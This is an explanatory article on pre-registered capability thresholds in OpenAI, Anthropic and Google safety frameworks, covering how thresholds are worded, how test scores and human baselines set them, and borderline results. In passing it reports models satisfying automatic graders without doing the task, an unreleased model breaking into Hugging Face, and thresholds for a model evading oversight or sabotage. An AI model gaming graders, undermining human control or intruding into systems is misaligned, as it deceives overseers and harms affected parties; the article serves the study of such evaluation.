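# Pre-registered capability thresholds for frontier AI models and how results near a threshold are judged

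## What capability thresholds are and why developers fix them in advance

A capability threshold describes, in writing, an ability that would require an AI model's developer to add stronger safeguards. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models have published thresholds since 2023, along with promises about what they will do once a model reaches one. They use tests to find out whether a model has reached a threshold, and for some tests they set in advance the score that will count as a warning.

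Developers usually publish the results in a system card, their report on a new model. In the persuasion section of the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI wrote that, based on "pre-registered thresholds", the model's speech was low risk but "the text modality marginally crossed into medium risk". GPT-4o was OpenAI's main model at the time, and the text modality is its written output. Medium was one of four risk levels, which OpenAI has since cut to two. These levels mostly measured capability. Pre-registration comes from medical research, where it is stricter. A marginal crossing is a result so close to the threshold that a reasonable change in the measurement or scoring could have put it on the other side.

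### If-then commitments

Capability thresholds are part of frontier safety frameworks, documents that consist mainly of if-then commitments: if a model has a certain capability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place before releasing it or training it further. The capability that triggers the commitment is the threshold. The safeguards can include training the model to refuse certain requests, watching for misuse, limiting access, or guarding the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run). In its first framework, for example, OpenAI undertook not to release a model that would enable anyone who had taken an introductory biology course to create a biological threat, until safeguards had reduced the danger.

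People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that a developer should promise to take certain precautions if a model reaches a capability threshold. Someone who thinks models are decades away from the threshold gives up little by agreeing, while someone who expects a model to reach it next year gets a promise they expect to take effect soon.

There are two reasons to set a capability threshold before any model reaches it. First, safeguards such as hardened security take time to put in place. OpenAI (2023) made this point in its first framework, and so worded its rules to apply when the company forecasts that a model will reach a level, as well as when one has reached it. Second, by the time a developer is testing a finished model, it has spent heavily on the model and wants to ship it, which makes this a bad time to start deciding how much capability is too much.

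The frameworks differ considerably in their details, but they share some features. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The features it found in common include conditions for halting development, an intention to test models at their full ability, a timetable for the tests, some form of oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy. The update procedure is important because the developers wrote these commitments themselves and can change them.

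### From four levels to two

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. The beta covered cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and do AI research without human direction. OpenAI defined four levels in each category. The levels for persuasion were as follows:

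| Level | Persuasive ability | What OpenAI could do with a model still at this level after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Comparable to a low-quality article | Release it and develop it further |
| Medium | Comparable to typical human writing, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source | Release it and develop it further |
| High | Comparable to a "country-wide change agent" | Develop it further, but not release it |
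| Critical | Strong enough to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Neither, apart from work that makes it safer |

OpenAI called the boundaries between the levels "speculative" and expected to refine them.

Under the beta, OpenAI rated each model before and after applying "mitigations" (its word for safeguards). It could release a model only if the rating after mitigations was medium or below. If the rating before mitigations was high, OpenAI had to strengthen its protection against theft of the model, even if the finished product refused every dangerous request.

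A model's overall rating was the rating of its highest-risk category. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews test results and advises the company's leadership, recommended "borderline medium" for persuasion before mitigations and low for every other category, so the model was rated medium overall. The borderline result did not affect release, because OpenAI was as free to release a medium-risk model as a low-risk one. If the result had been just above the line between medium and high, the company would have had to hold the model back until mitigations lowered the score.

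At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, with thresholds for the risks they would consider intolerable. The promise was voluntary, but it turned a practice at a few laboratories into something like an industry norm. In a progress report before the next summit, in Paris, OpenAI (2025) described the Preparedness Framework as its guide to releasing its most advanced models safely.

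Two months after that report, OpenAI replaced the beta with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, which has only two levels. High covers capabilities that significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a model at this level needs adequate safeguards before release. Critical covers capabilities that create a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, and a model at this level needs safeguards while it is still in development. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

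OpenAI said it dropped the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. GPT-4o fits that description, since no release rule depended on the threshold it had crossed. The same revision removed persuasion from the framework, so a new model with GPT-4o's persuasion result would not be rated for it. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, that it would address persuasion by limiting political use of its products and investigating misuse.

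### The versions in force in December 2026

Version 2 still appears to be OpenAI's operative text, although the company has been talking about replacing it for months. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI considered the framework, most of which dates to December 2023, a poor fit for the systems it now builds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted the same day, gives the background. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and there was early evidence that the coming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

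Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the threshold, and linked to the April 2025 framework as the standard it had applied. But OpenAI had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, and Astra seems to have reached Critical before that update.

OpenAI's publications since then concern training as much as release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and said OpenAI was "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Neither post seems to have brought a version 3. On 30 November,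 according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company's two most senior executives called for thresholds common to the whole industry, the first of which would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. The proposal invites competitors to take part but does not yet bind anyone.

OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal duties, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When OpenAI announced it, the company said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach. The two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the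 persuasion category that OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also remains in force, with changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of dated safety goals the company has completed or changed, has entries as late as 19 October 2026. Anyone reading an old ruling by either company therefore has to look up the version in force on that date.

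### What pre-registration means

Suppose a company tests a useless drug and measures ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the company then reports that outcome as if it had been the main one all along, the drug will appear to work. The company could also create a false success by changing the cut-off after seeing the data, for example by counting a 30% fall in symptoms as an improvement because a 50% cut-off showed no benefit, or by stopping the trial when the results happen to look good.

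Pre-registration prevents these moves. The people running a clinical trial record the main outcome, the number of patients and related details in a public registry before they enrol the first patient. The leading medical journals have required this for publication since 2005. The entry is dated, and anyone can compare it with the published paper. Psychologists adopted the practice in the 2010s, after many well-known findings in their field had failed to replicate. They file a time-stamped hypothesis and analysis plan, and some journals now accept a study based on its plan, before there are any results. Researchers can still run other analyses, but they cannot present them as part of the plan.

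The same temptations exist in testing a model. A developer that has just seen a score of 62 can persuade itself that the threshold should have been 65, that the test was poor, or that different prompts would have been more realistic. If it wrote down a threshold of 60 before the test, it has to explain why a score of 62 doesn't count as crossing it.

For GPT-4o's persuasion test, OpenAI published neither the threshold nor the date it was set, and it pointed to no registry. Readers have to trust the company that the threshold was set first. An internal record still constrains the staff who run the tests and gives the Safety Advisory Group a standard for judging the result. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, employees can also request a summary of test results and report suspected violations of the policy. But a private record cannot protect outsiders from a company that quietly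 revises its threshold, and that protection is the main purpose of a public registry.

Version 2 also leaves more room for judgment at the final step than a registered trial normally would. Its "indicative thresholds" are test scores that OpenAI has "pre-determined" as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold, but the verdict also rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. This is defensible because tests of new capabilities go wrong in unforeseen ways, and a developer that followed the score mechanically would be stuck with the error. However, pre-registration is meant to limit the use of judgment after the score is known.

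### Capability, score and risk

A capability is something a model can do. A score is the result of one test of that capability, using particular prompts, tools and graders. Risk is the likelihood and size of harm, which also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards are in place and how well potential victims can defend themselves. OpenAI's beta Preparedness Framework conflated capability and risk by defining "risk levels" largely in terms of capabilities.

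In the GPT-4o tests, scores did not always reflect what the model could do. A few attempts at the autonomy tests satisfied the automatic grader, but people who read the transcripts found that the model had not done the task. In one case it had set up a web server with the right interface but left out the part that was supposed to run a language model. Tests can also understate a model's abilities, which is harder to spot, because a model can fail just for lack of a better prompt or tool. For this reason OpenAI treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". GPT-4o scored 69% on a set of questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and its rating for biological threats was low. The 69% means little unless one knows what score would have indicated a dangerous level of help.

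A model's risk can also change while its capabilities stay the same. A highly capable model may pose little danger behind strict access controls but much more if it is stolen. Risk can change even when the model and its safeguards do not. If a competitor releases an equally capable model without safeguards, overall risk rises and OpenAI's own safeguards prevent less of the harm. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements in that case, provided that it says so publicly, judges that doing so does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor.

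Version 2 lists the capability threshold, the associated risk and the required safeguards in their own columns, and treats test scores separately, as proxies. Despite its wording, the GPT-4o sentence therefore means only that, in a study of political persuasion, the model's text just passed the mark OpenAI had chosen as a sign of medium persuasive ability. The study measured shifts in participants' opinions and did not test how much harm such text would do once millions of people could generate it.

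## How a capability threshold is worded

The wording of a capability threshold comes from a threat model, which describes who might use an AI model to cause harm, what harm they might cause, and how. The clearest example is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. Google identifies the main routes by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum capability a model would need for such a route to work.

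### From a threat model to a threshold

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. A terrorist attack with a known biological or chemical agent shows how they apply:

- Plausible: OpenAI can trace a causal route from the model to severe harm. Here, someone who wants to kill many people asks the model how to make the agent, and the model corrects their mistakes in the laboratory.
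- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm. For biology, it tests knowledge of five stages, from having the idea to releasing the agent.
- Severe: the attack could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, which meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm.
- Net new: without frontier AI, the outcome is out of reach at that scale, for that attacker or at that cost. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had no AI, but it had trained chemists and a great deal of money. A novice doing the same would be new.
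- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it has begun.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what the novices would have had anyway, and OpenAI's baseline for this is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The threshold refers to novices because the threat model concerns people who lack the skill to make a weapon themselves, and to known threats because such people would presumably copy a weapon rather than invent one. The Critical threshold is based on a different scenario, in which an expert uses the model to develop a new threat about as dangerous as the worst known pathogens.

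The criteria also determine which capabilities get no threshold. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It dropped persuasion because the risk did not fit the criteria, but did not specify which one the risk failed. It seems most likely to have failed the last criterion, since political manipulation tends to work slowly and other people can respond to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. Google still has a critical level for harmful manipulation, though it labels that level exploratory.

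### The current thresholds, part by part

The table below breaks the thresholds of three developers into their parts. OpenAI's thresholds come from its April 2025 framework. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that the company was still applying that framework in October 2026. Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, and Google's from version 3.1 of its framework, dated 17 April. CB-1 and CB-2 are short names for Anthropic's thresholds on known and novel chemical or biological weapons. "Uplift" is the extra ability a model gives an attacker, and a zero-day exploit attacks a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

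| Threshold | Who acts | Task | Degree of help or performance | Compared with | What the model must do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry: OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known threats | "Meaningful" help that enables them to do it | Tools of 2021 | Nothing |
| Biology and chemistry: OpenAI Critical | An expert, or the model itself | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or make a regulated or novel one | Enables the expert, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle | Not stated | Nothing in the expert's case, otherwise everything |
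| Biology and chemistry: Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Obtain and deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Helps "significantly" | Not stated | Nothing |
| Biology and chemistry: Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Design and deploy a novel weapon | Replaces a scarce world-leading specialist | Best AI models of 2023 | Nothing |
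| Biology and chemistry: Google | Actors with low to medium resources | Attacks in "reference scenarios" | Uplift that adds expected harm at "severe scale" | No generative AI | Nothing |
| Cybersecurity: OpenAI High | Not stated | Scale up cyber operations | Removes bottlenecks | "Existing" bottlenecks | Whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws |
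| Cybersecurity: OpenAI Critical | The model, with tools | Build zero-day exploits, or devise and carry out novel attacks | All severity levels in many hardened critical systems, or success against hardened targets | Not stated | Everything, though in the second case a person supplies a high-level goal |
| Cybersecurity: Google | Not stated | High-impact attacks | "Sufficient" uplift to add expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI | Nothing |
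| AI research: OpenAI High | OpenAI's researchers | Their own research | Equivalent to a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them | The same researchers in 2024 | An assistant's work |
| AI research: OpenAI Critical | The model | Improve AI models | A "superhuman" research scientist, or a new model generation in one-fifth of the time for several months | Progress in 2024 | All of the research |
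| AI research: Anthropic | The model, or Anthropic using it | Anthropic's research | Replaces all research staff at a cost within a factor of five, or doubles the rate of progress | Staff costs, or progress without much AI help | Everything in the first case |
| AI research: Google acceleration | Not stated | AI development | Progress "substantially" faster | Historical rates | Not stated |
| AI research: Google automation | The model | The work of any Google team improving AI | Full automation at roughly comparable cost | The team's cost | Everything |

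Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cybersecurity.

A fixed baseline, such as 2021 tools or 2023 models, keeps the threshold from moving. If a developer instead compared its model with whatever else was on the market, the threshold would rise each time a rival released something better, and models might never cross it. But a fixed baseline becomes harder to test against over time, because a control group in 2026 needs internet search without AI-written answers, and its members may already have learned some biology from a chatbot.

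Google's thresholds for biology and cybersecurity depend on expected harm, which is roughly the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A tester cannot calculate this from a model's performance alone, because someone also has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. The thresholds therefore include a judgment about risk. OpenAI's biology wording is closer to a pure description of ability, though deciding what counts as "meaningful" requires some of the same judgment.

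### Words without a sharp boundary

More testing can reduce uncertainty about what a model can do, but not about how many systems count as "many". Even if OpenAI knew exactly which systems a model could break into, and how reliably, somebody would still have to decide whether that was enough, because no exact number separates "a few" from "many". As models improve by small steps, one of them is likely to be a borderline case.

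"Meaningful" is similarly hard to apply in biology, and Anthropic's "significantly help" is no clearer. Suppose that in a hypothetical experiment, 5% of novices complete a difficult laboratory task with 2021 tools and 8% complete it with the model's help. The model has raised the success rate by three percentage points, or by 60% in relative terms. Whether that help is meaningful seems to depend on how many people would try and how bad one success would be, and the experiment measures neither.

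Biologists could disagree about whether a known virus with one altered trait is "novel". In cybersecurity, most attacks reuse known techniques, so the novelty may lie in the combination. OpenAI gives two examples of novelty: attacks using new zero-days, and new methods of command and control, which attackers use to direct machines they have taken over. People could still disagree about whether an attack made of ten familiar steps in an unfamiliar order is novel.

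"Hardened" describes a system that its owners have strengthened against attack. OpenAI writes "reasonably hardened" in the High threshold and "hardened" in the Critical one, so part of the difference between the two levels depends on the word "reasonably".

Under OpenAI's lagging indicator for AI research, the faster pace must continue "sustainably for several months". In its example, a model generation takes four weeks, so three months at that pace would produce about three generations. It is unclear what OpenAI should conclude if the pace dropped after ten weeks. Confirmation also takes months, although the company's rule for a Critical model is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", could give an earlier warning but is not quantified. Google's acceleration level has a similar delay because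 it applies to a model that "has been used" to speed up AI progress.

### What would count as "many hardened real-world critical systems"

One of the two ways a model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is to find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at all severity levels, in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".

In a hypothetical test, a developer gives a model 20 widely used products, fully patched and running as isolated copies in a laboratory. The model builds working exploits for six of them: two web browsers, an operating system, a database, a program that manages virtual machines, and a factory controller. Engineers choose the products, start every run and restart two that stall.

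One careful reader could decide that the model has reached Critical because the six products run on a vast number of machines, their makers have spent years looking for such flaws, and nobody told the model where to look. She regards the restarts as routine maintenance.

Another evaluator could decide that the model has not crossed the threshold, because it failed on 14 of the 20 products. He could add that only the factory controller is critical in the way that a power station is, and that a laboratory copy lacks the security staff who would watch over the real one. He also counts the restarts as human intervention, which leaves at most four successes. The two evaluators might also disagree about whether "all severity levels" means one exploit at each level or a general ability to exploit flaws of every level.

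The two readers agree on every fact about the test, and neither has misread the threshold's wording. To convince both, the developer would need something like working exploits for several dozen products from different industries, including equipment that controls power or water. It would have to test the exploits against the defences a competent operator would use, confirm with the products' makers that the flaws were new, and produce logs showing no human input after the first instruction. That would be slow and expensive, and a test on live equipment would need the operator's permission. In practice, a developer will probably have to decide with less evidence than this.

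Published summaries of the threshold differ on human involvement. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) repeated the framework's wording. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that its model Astra met the threshold, it described the ability as exploiting flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". Help Net Security paraphrased the same threshold as "with no human involved". The two restarted runs fit OpenAI's summary but may not fit Help Net Security's. OpenAI's summary also leaves out the severity levels and the word "critical". The framework remains the standard, but someone who read only the announcement would expect a lower threshold.

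### Thresholds with numbers

The thresholds for AI research include several numbers. Anthropic uses an example to explain what it means by doubling the rate of progress. If a developer triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a normal year, it achieves a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold scaleup in one year, rather than an 18-fold one.

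A developer can count its computing power, but it has to estimate the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose it estimates a total scaleup of 40-fold in a year. This represents ln 40 ÷ ln 9, or about 1.7, normal years' progress, which is well short of the threshold. If the efficiency estimate was too low by a factor of two, an error that would be easy to make, the true scaleup was 80-fold. That represents 1.99 normal years' progress, which is almost at the threshold.

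For the doubling to count, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such contributions. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. The first of the two baseline rates can only be estimated, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed this year without AI.

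Anthropic has revised this threshold twice in 2026. The February version referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and that doubling productivity need not double progress. In April, Anthropic (2026) specified that it meant the rate of progress. By July, the company was also considering the possibility that AI tools might speed up research dramatically while other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace flat. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

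Anthropic has had trouble both defining its AI self-improvement threshold and measuring against it. The company disclosed in a stock-market filing that it might soon reach the threshold and that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

OpenAI's one-fifth threshold has a different weakness. It depends on how long a "generational model improvement" takes, but there is no unit for measuring such an improvement. OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to its successor, o3. To identify an equivalent step today, the company would have to compare gains on tests where newer models may already score near the maximum, or on new tests that nobody ran in 2024.

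A threshold can instead use a quantity that is easy to compute, and OpenAI has proposed perplexity for thresholds common to the whole industry. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

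Perplexity can be measured precisely, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can break into a power station. The rate of AI progress is much more closely related to the danger, but it is also much harder to measure. A numerical threshold still limits disagreement about whether it has been crossed, since a 20% speed-up is clearly not a doubling. It helps least when a result is near the threshold, because the measurement error may be larger than the gap between the two.

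### Criticism of the wording

AI Lab Watch, a site that follows developers' safety practices, reviewed OpenAI's second framework in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The reviewer thought the framework was clearly better than the first but "underspecified", and was "moderately worried" about the thresholds. The reviewer also complained that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify how confident OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work. If that is right, the safeguards required once a model reaches a threshold are as open to interpretation as the threshold itself.

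When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it admitted that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, but Google still warns that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Anthropic defends the flexibility by arguing that AI is developing too fast for anyone to specify in advance which tests will be conclusive. It accepts the drawback that two developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to judge whether a developer's case for safety is adequate.

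Some vagueness in a threshold is reasonable. If OpenAI had written "30 systems", a model that could break into only 29 would fall short, even if one of them was a national power grid. Developers should still explain some of their terms. Anthropic added footnotes to CB-2 explaining that a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, that the "small number" of specialists might be hundreds, and that the weapons could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. OpenAI could explain "many" and "hardened" in the same way without reducing the threshold to a test score.

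A developer can also word a threshold so that unresolved doubt about a model counts towards crossing it. Google has a lower tier of "tracked" levels, one of which concerns a model's ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight. A model reaches that level when, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Anthropic's threshold for sabotage similarly applies once it is "plausible" that an AI system could carry it out, though people can still disagree about what is plausible. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds describe what a model can do, but do not specify how to classify a model when the company does not know whether it has those capabilities.

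## How test scores are tied to a threshold before testing

A capability threshold such as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices does not specify a test or a score, so before testing a model, its developer has to decide which tests to use and what scores would be a warning.

OpenAI uses two kinds of test. It runs automated "scalable evaluations" on every model its framework covers, and sets an indicative threshold for each evaluation in advance. It uses slower "deep dives" to check whether the automated scores reflect what the model can do. In a deep dive, experts might try to get dangerous help from the model by hand, or an outside organisation might measure how much the model helps people in a real laboratory.

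OpenAI's staff put the automated results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a deep dive. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the automated tests as cheap and the deep dives as rigorous but less frequent. Running the cheap tests first makes sense, but if a capable model does badly on them, the group may see no reason to order the deep dive that would reveal its capability.

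OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether Astra could break into a web browser without help. The model succeeded after 29 hours, but experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the released version. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the released version. An automatic grader that checked only whether the attack worked would have counted the first success.

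OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of flagged models that have the capability, and recall is the share of models with the capability that are flagged. A developer can usually raise recall by lowering the indicative threshold, but it will also flag more models that lack the capability. A false alarm leads to unnecessary safeguards, while a miss can leave a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

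### Alert thresholds and rule-out tests

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below the point where it thinks a model would reach a critical capability level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company looks at it more closely and has time to prepare a response before a model reaches the critical level.

The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level should depend on how fast models improve, how long safeguards take to prepare and how often the company runs the test. Suppose that a score of 80% corresponds to the critical level, scores rise by 5 points a month, safeguards take three months, and the company tests every two months. A model could pass the alert threshold the day after a test, so the company might not find out for two months, and would then need three more to prepare safeguards. Scores would rise by 5 × (2 + 3) = 25 points, so the alert threshold should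 be 55%. These numbers are invented, and real progress is less regular. A new model that scores 30 points higher than the last one could pass both levels at once.

Anthropic's system cards have distinguished between tests that can rule a capability out and tests that can rule it in. A rule-out test measures something a dangerous model would have to be able to do, such as answering questions about laboratory work. A low score is reassuring, but a high score is weak evidence of danger, because a model can know the answers without being much help to an attacker. A rule-in test measures something much closer to the real danger. If novices with the model's help complete a difficult laboratory procedure that a control group cannot, that is strong evidence of the capability. If they fail, the procedure may just have been too hard, or the novices may not have known what to ask.

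A model can therefore pass the rule-out test and fail the rule-in test, which leaves the developer unable to say whether the model has the capability. A single test can also have two cut-offs. For example, a developer might decide that a score below 50% rules the capability out, a score above 80% rules it in, and a score in between means more evidence is needed.

OpenAI's indicative thresholds are closer to the rule-out kind. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says that some tests can help rule a capability out, but that passing them "does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached". Even a rule-out result has limits. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI's announcement of Astra's predecessor, put that model below the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. But OpenAI acknowledged there that benchmark thresholds cannot cover every way of using a model or combining it with other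 tools, and gave this as one reason for adding stronger safeguards.

### Choosing a number from human scores

OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about helping novices, but its indicative thresholds come from the scores of human experts. OpenAI reasons that novices mainly lack practical laboratory skill, including the ability to work out why an experiment has failed. If a model answers questions about this skill better than most experts, a novice who uses it has something like an expert to consult. The tests do not measure whether the novice could follow the advice.

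The table shows the four tests as OpenAI used them for Astra in September 2026. The median comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published in February 2026, which covers a coding model.

| Test | Questions | Human test-takers | Human scores | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 156, open-ended | 12 experts with PhDs | 80th percentile 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 322, multiple-choice | 36 virology experts | Mean 22.1%, 78th percentile 30.8% | 31% |
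| ProtocolQA | 108, open-ended | 19 scientists with PhDs | Median 42%, 80th percentile 54% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60, multiple-choice | Number not stated | Consensus 80% | 80% |

The 80th percentile is the score that four in five experts fall below. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, then invented three realistic mistakes for each. The person or model taking the test has to find and correct the mistake. The procedures are not available online, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. The experts scored low on the virology test partly because each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones.

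The human score OpenAI chooses as its threshold can determine whether a model reaches it. On ProtocolQA, Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% if its refusals count as correct answers. Both scores are below OpenAI's threshold, the 80th percentile of experts. Astra would have reached a threshold set at the median expert's score, but only with refusals counted as correct.

The two system cards also describe some of the human scores differently. OpenAI called 22.1% the median virologist's score in February and the mean score in September. A model that scored 25% would have beaten the human comparison in the February card but missed the 31% threshold in the September one. On ProtocolQA, OpenAI called 54% the "consensus expert baseline" in February and the 80th percentile in September.

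A consensus score and a percentile measure different things. OpenAI calculates the consensus score on the tacit knowledge test by taking the experts' most common answer to each question as the group's answer. A group can score higher than its members. If five people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 68% of the time. The consensus score and the 80th percentile on ProtocolQA might both happen to be 54%, but it seems more likely that one of the labels is wrong.

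### How uncertain a human baseline is

OpenAI estimated the TroubleshootingBench threshold, the 80th percentile among all relevant experts, by testing only 12 of them, so a different 12 could have produced a different threshold.

The size of this error can be worked out without knowing anything about how the scores are spread. Let T be the true 80th percentile. If the 12 experts are a random sample, each has an 80% chance of scoring below T. The chance that exactly k of them do so is

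C(12, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2¹²⁻ᵏ,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 12. T lies between the 7th-lowest score and the highest score whenever 7, 8, 9, 10 or 11 of the experts score below it. The chances of these five outcomes are about 5%, 13%, 24%, 28% and 21%, which add up to 91%. There is a 7% chance that T is higher than all 12 scores and a 2% chance that it is below the 7th-lowest.

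The 7th-lowest of 12 scores is just above the middle of the group. So at this level of confidence, the 80th percentile could be anywhere from a roughly average score to the best score in the group.

OpenAI reports the 36.4% figure but not the 12 individual scores behind it. Suppose they were 18, 21, 23, 25, 27, 29, 30, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 46. A common formula for the 80th percentile gives 36.4, but the 91% confidence interval for the true 80th percentile runs from 30 to 46. A model that scored 40 would exceed the threshold, even though the true 80th percentile could easily be higher than 40. Another standard formula gives 38.6 for the same scores, so the choice of formula alone can move the threshold by about two points.

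More experts would narrow the interval. With 36, as on the virology test, an interval with about the same confidence runs from the 25th-lowest score to the fourth-highest. OpenAI could also publish the individual scores so readers could see how wide the interval is. If it was more worried about missing a dangerous model than about false alarms, it could put the threshold at the lower end of the interval.

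These calculations assume a random sample, and experts who agree to take a long test probably aren't one. They may have more free time or less experience than their colleagues. Their scores also depend on how much time they get, whether they can search the web, and whether the questions fall within their specialism. Testing more people under the same conditions would not remove these errors.

Human baselines also become less useful as models improve. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the model scored higher than any human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests. Even raising the threshold to the best expert's score would not change such a result. OpenAI is considering retiring TroubleshootingBench and the tacit knowledge test because models may be approaching the limit of what these tests can measure.

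### Setting a number without a human baseline

For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI tests whether a model can predict the results of unpublished experiments. There is no obvious group of people whose scores would mark the dangerous level, so the company sets score thresholds mostly by opinion. For three new tests, it chose them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

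In one test, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein called SHP2 affect its function. OpenAI measures the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average every time. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60, and Astra scored 0.40. It is hard to know how dangerous a model that scores 0.60 would be, because the protein is harmless and the test is a stand-in for the ability to design a more dangerous pathogen. A survey can show that experts regard 0.60 as impressive, but not that a model with that score could help someone create a new biological weapon.

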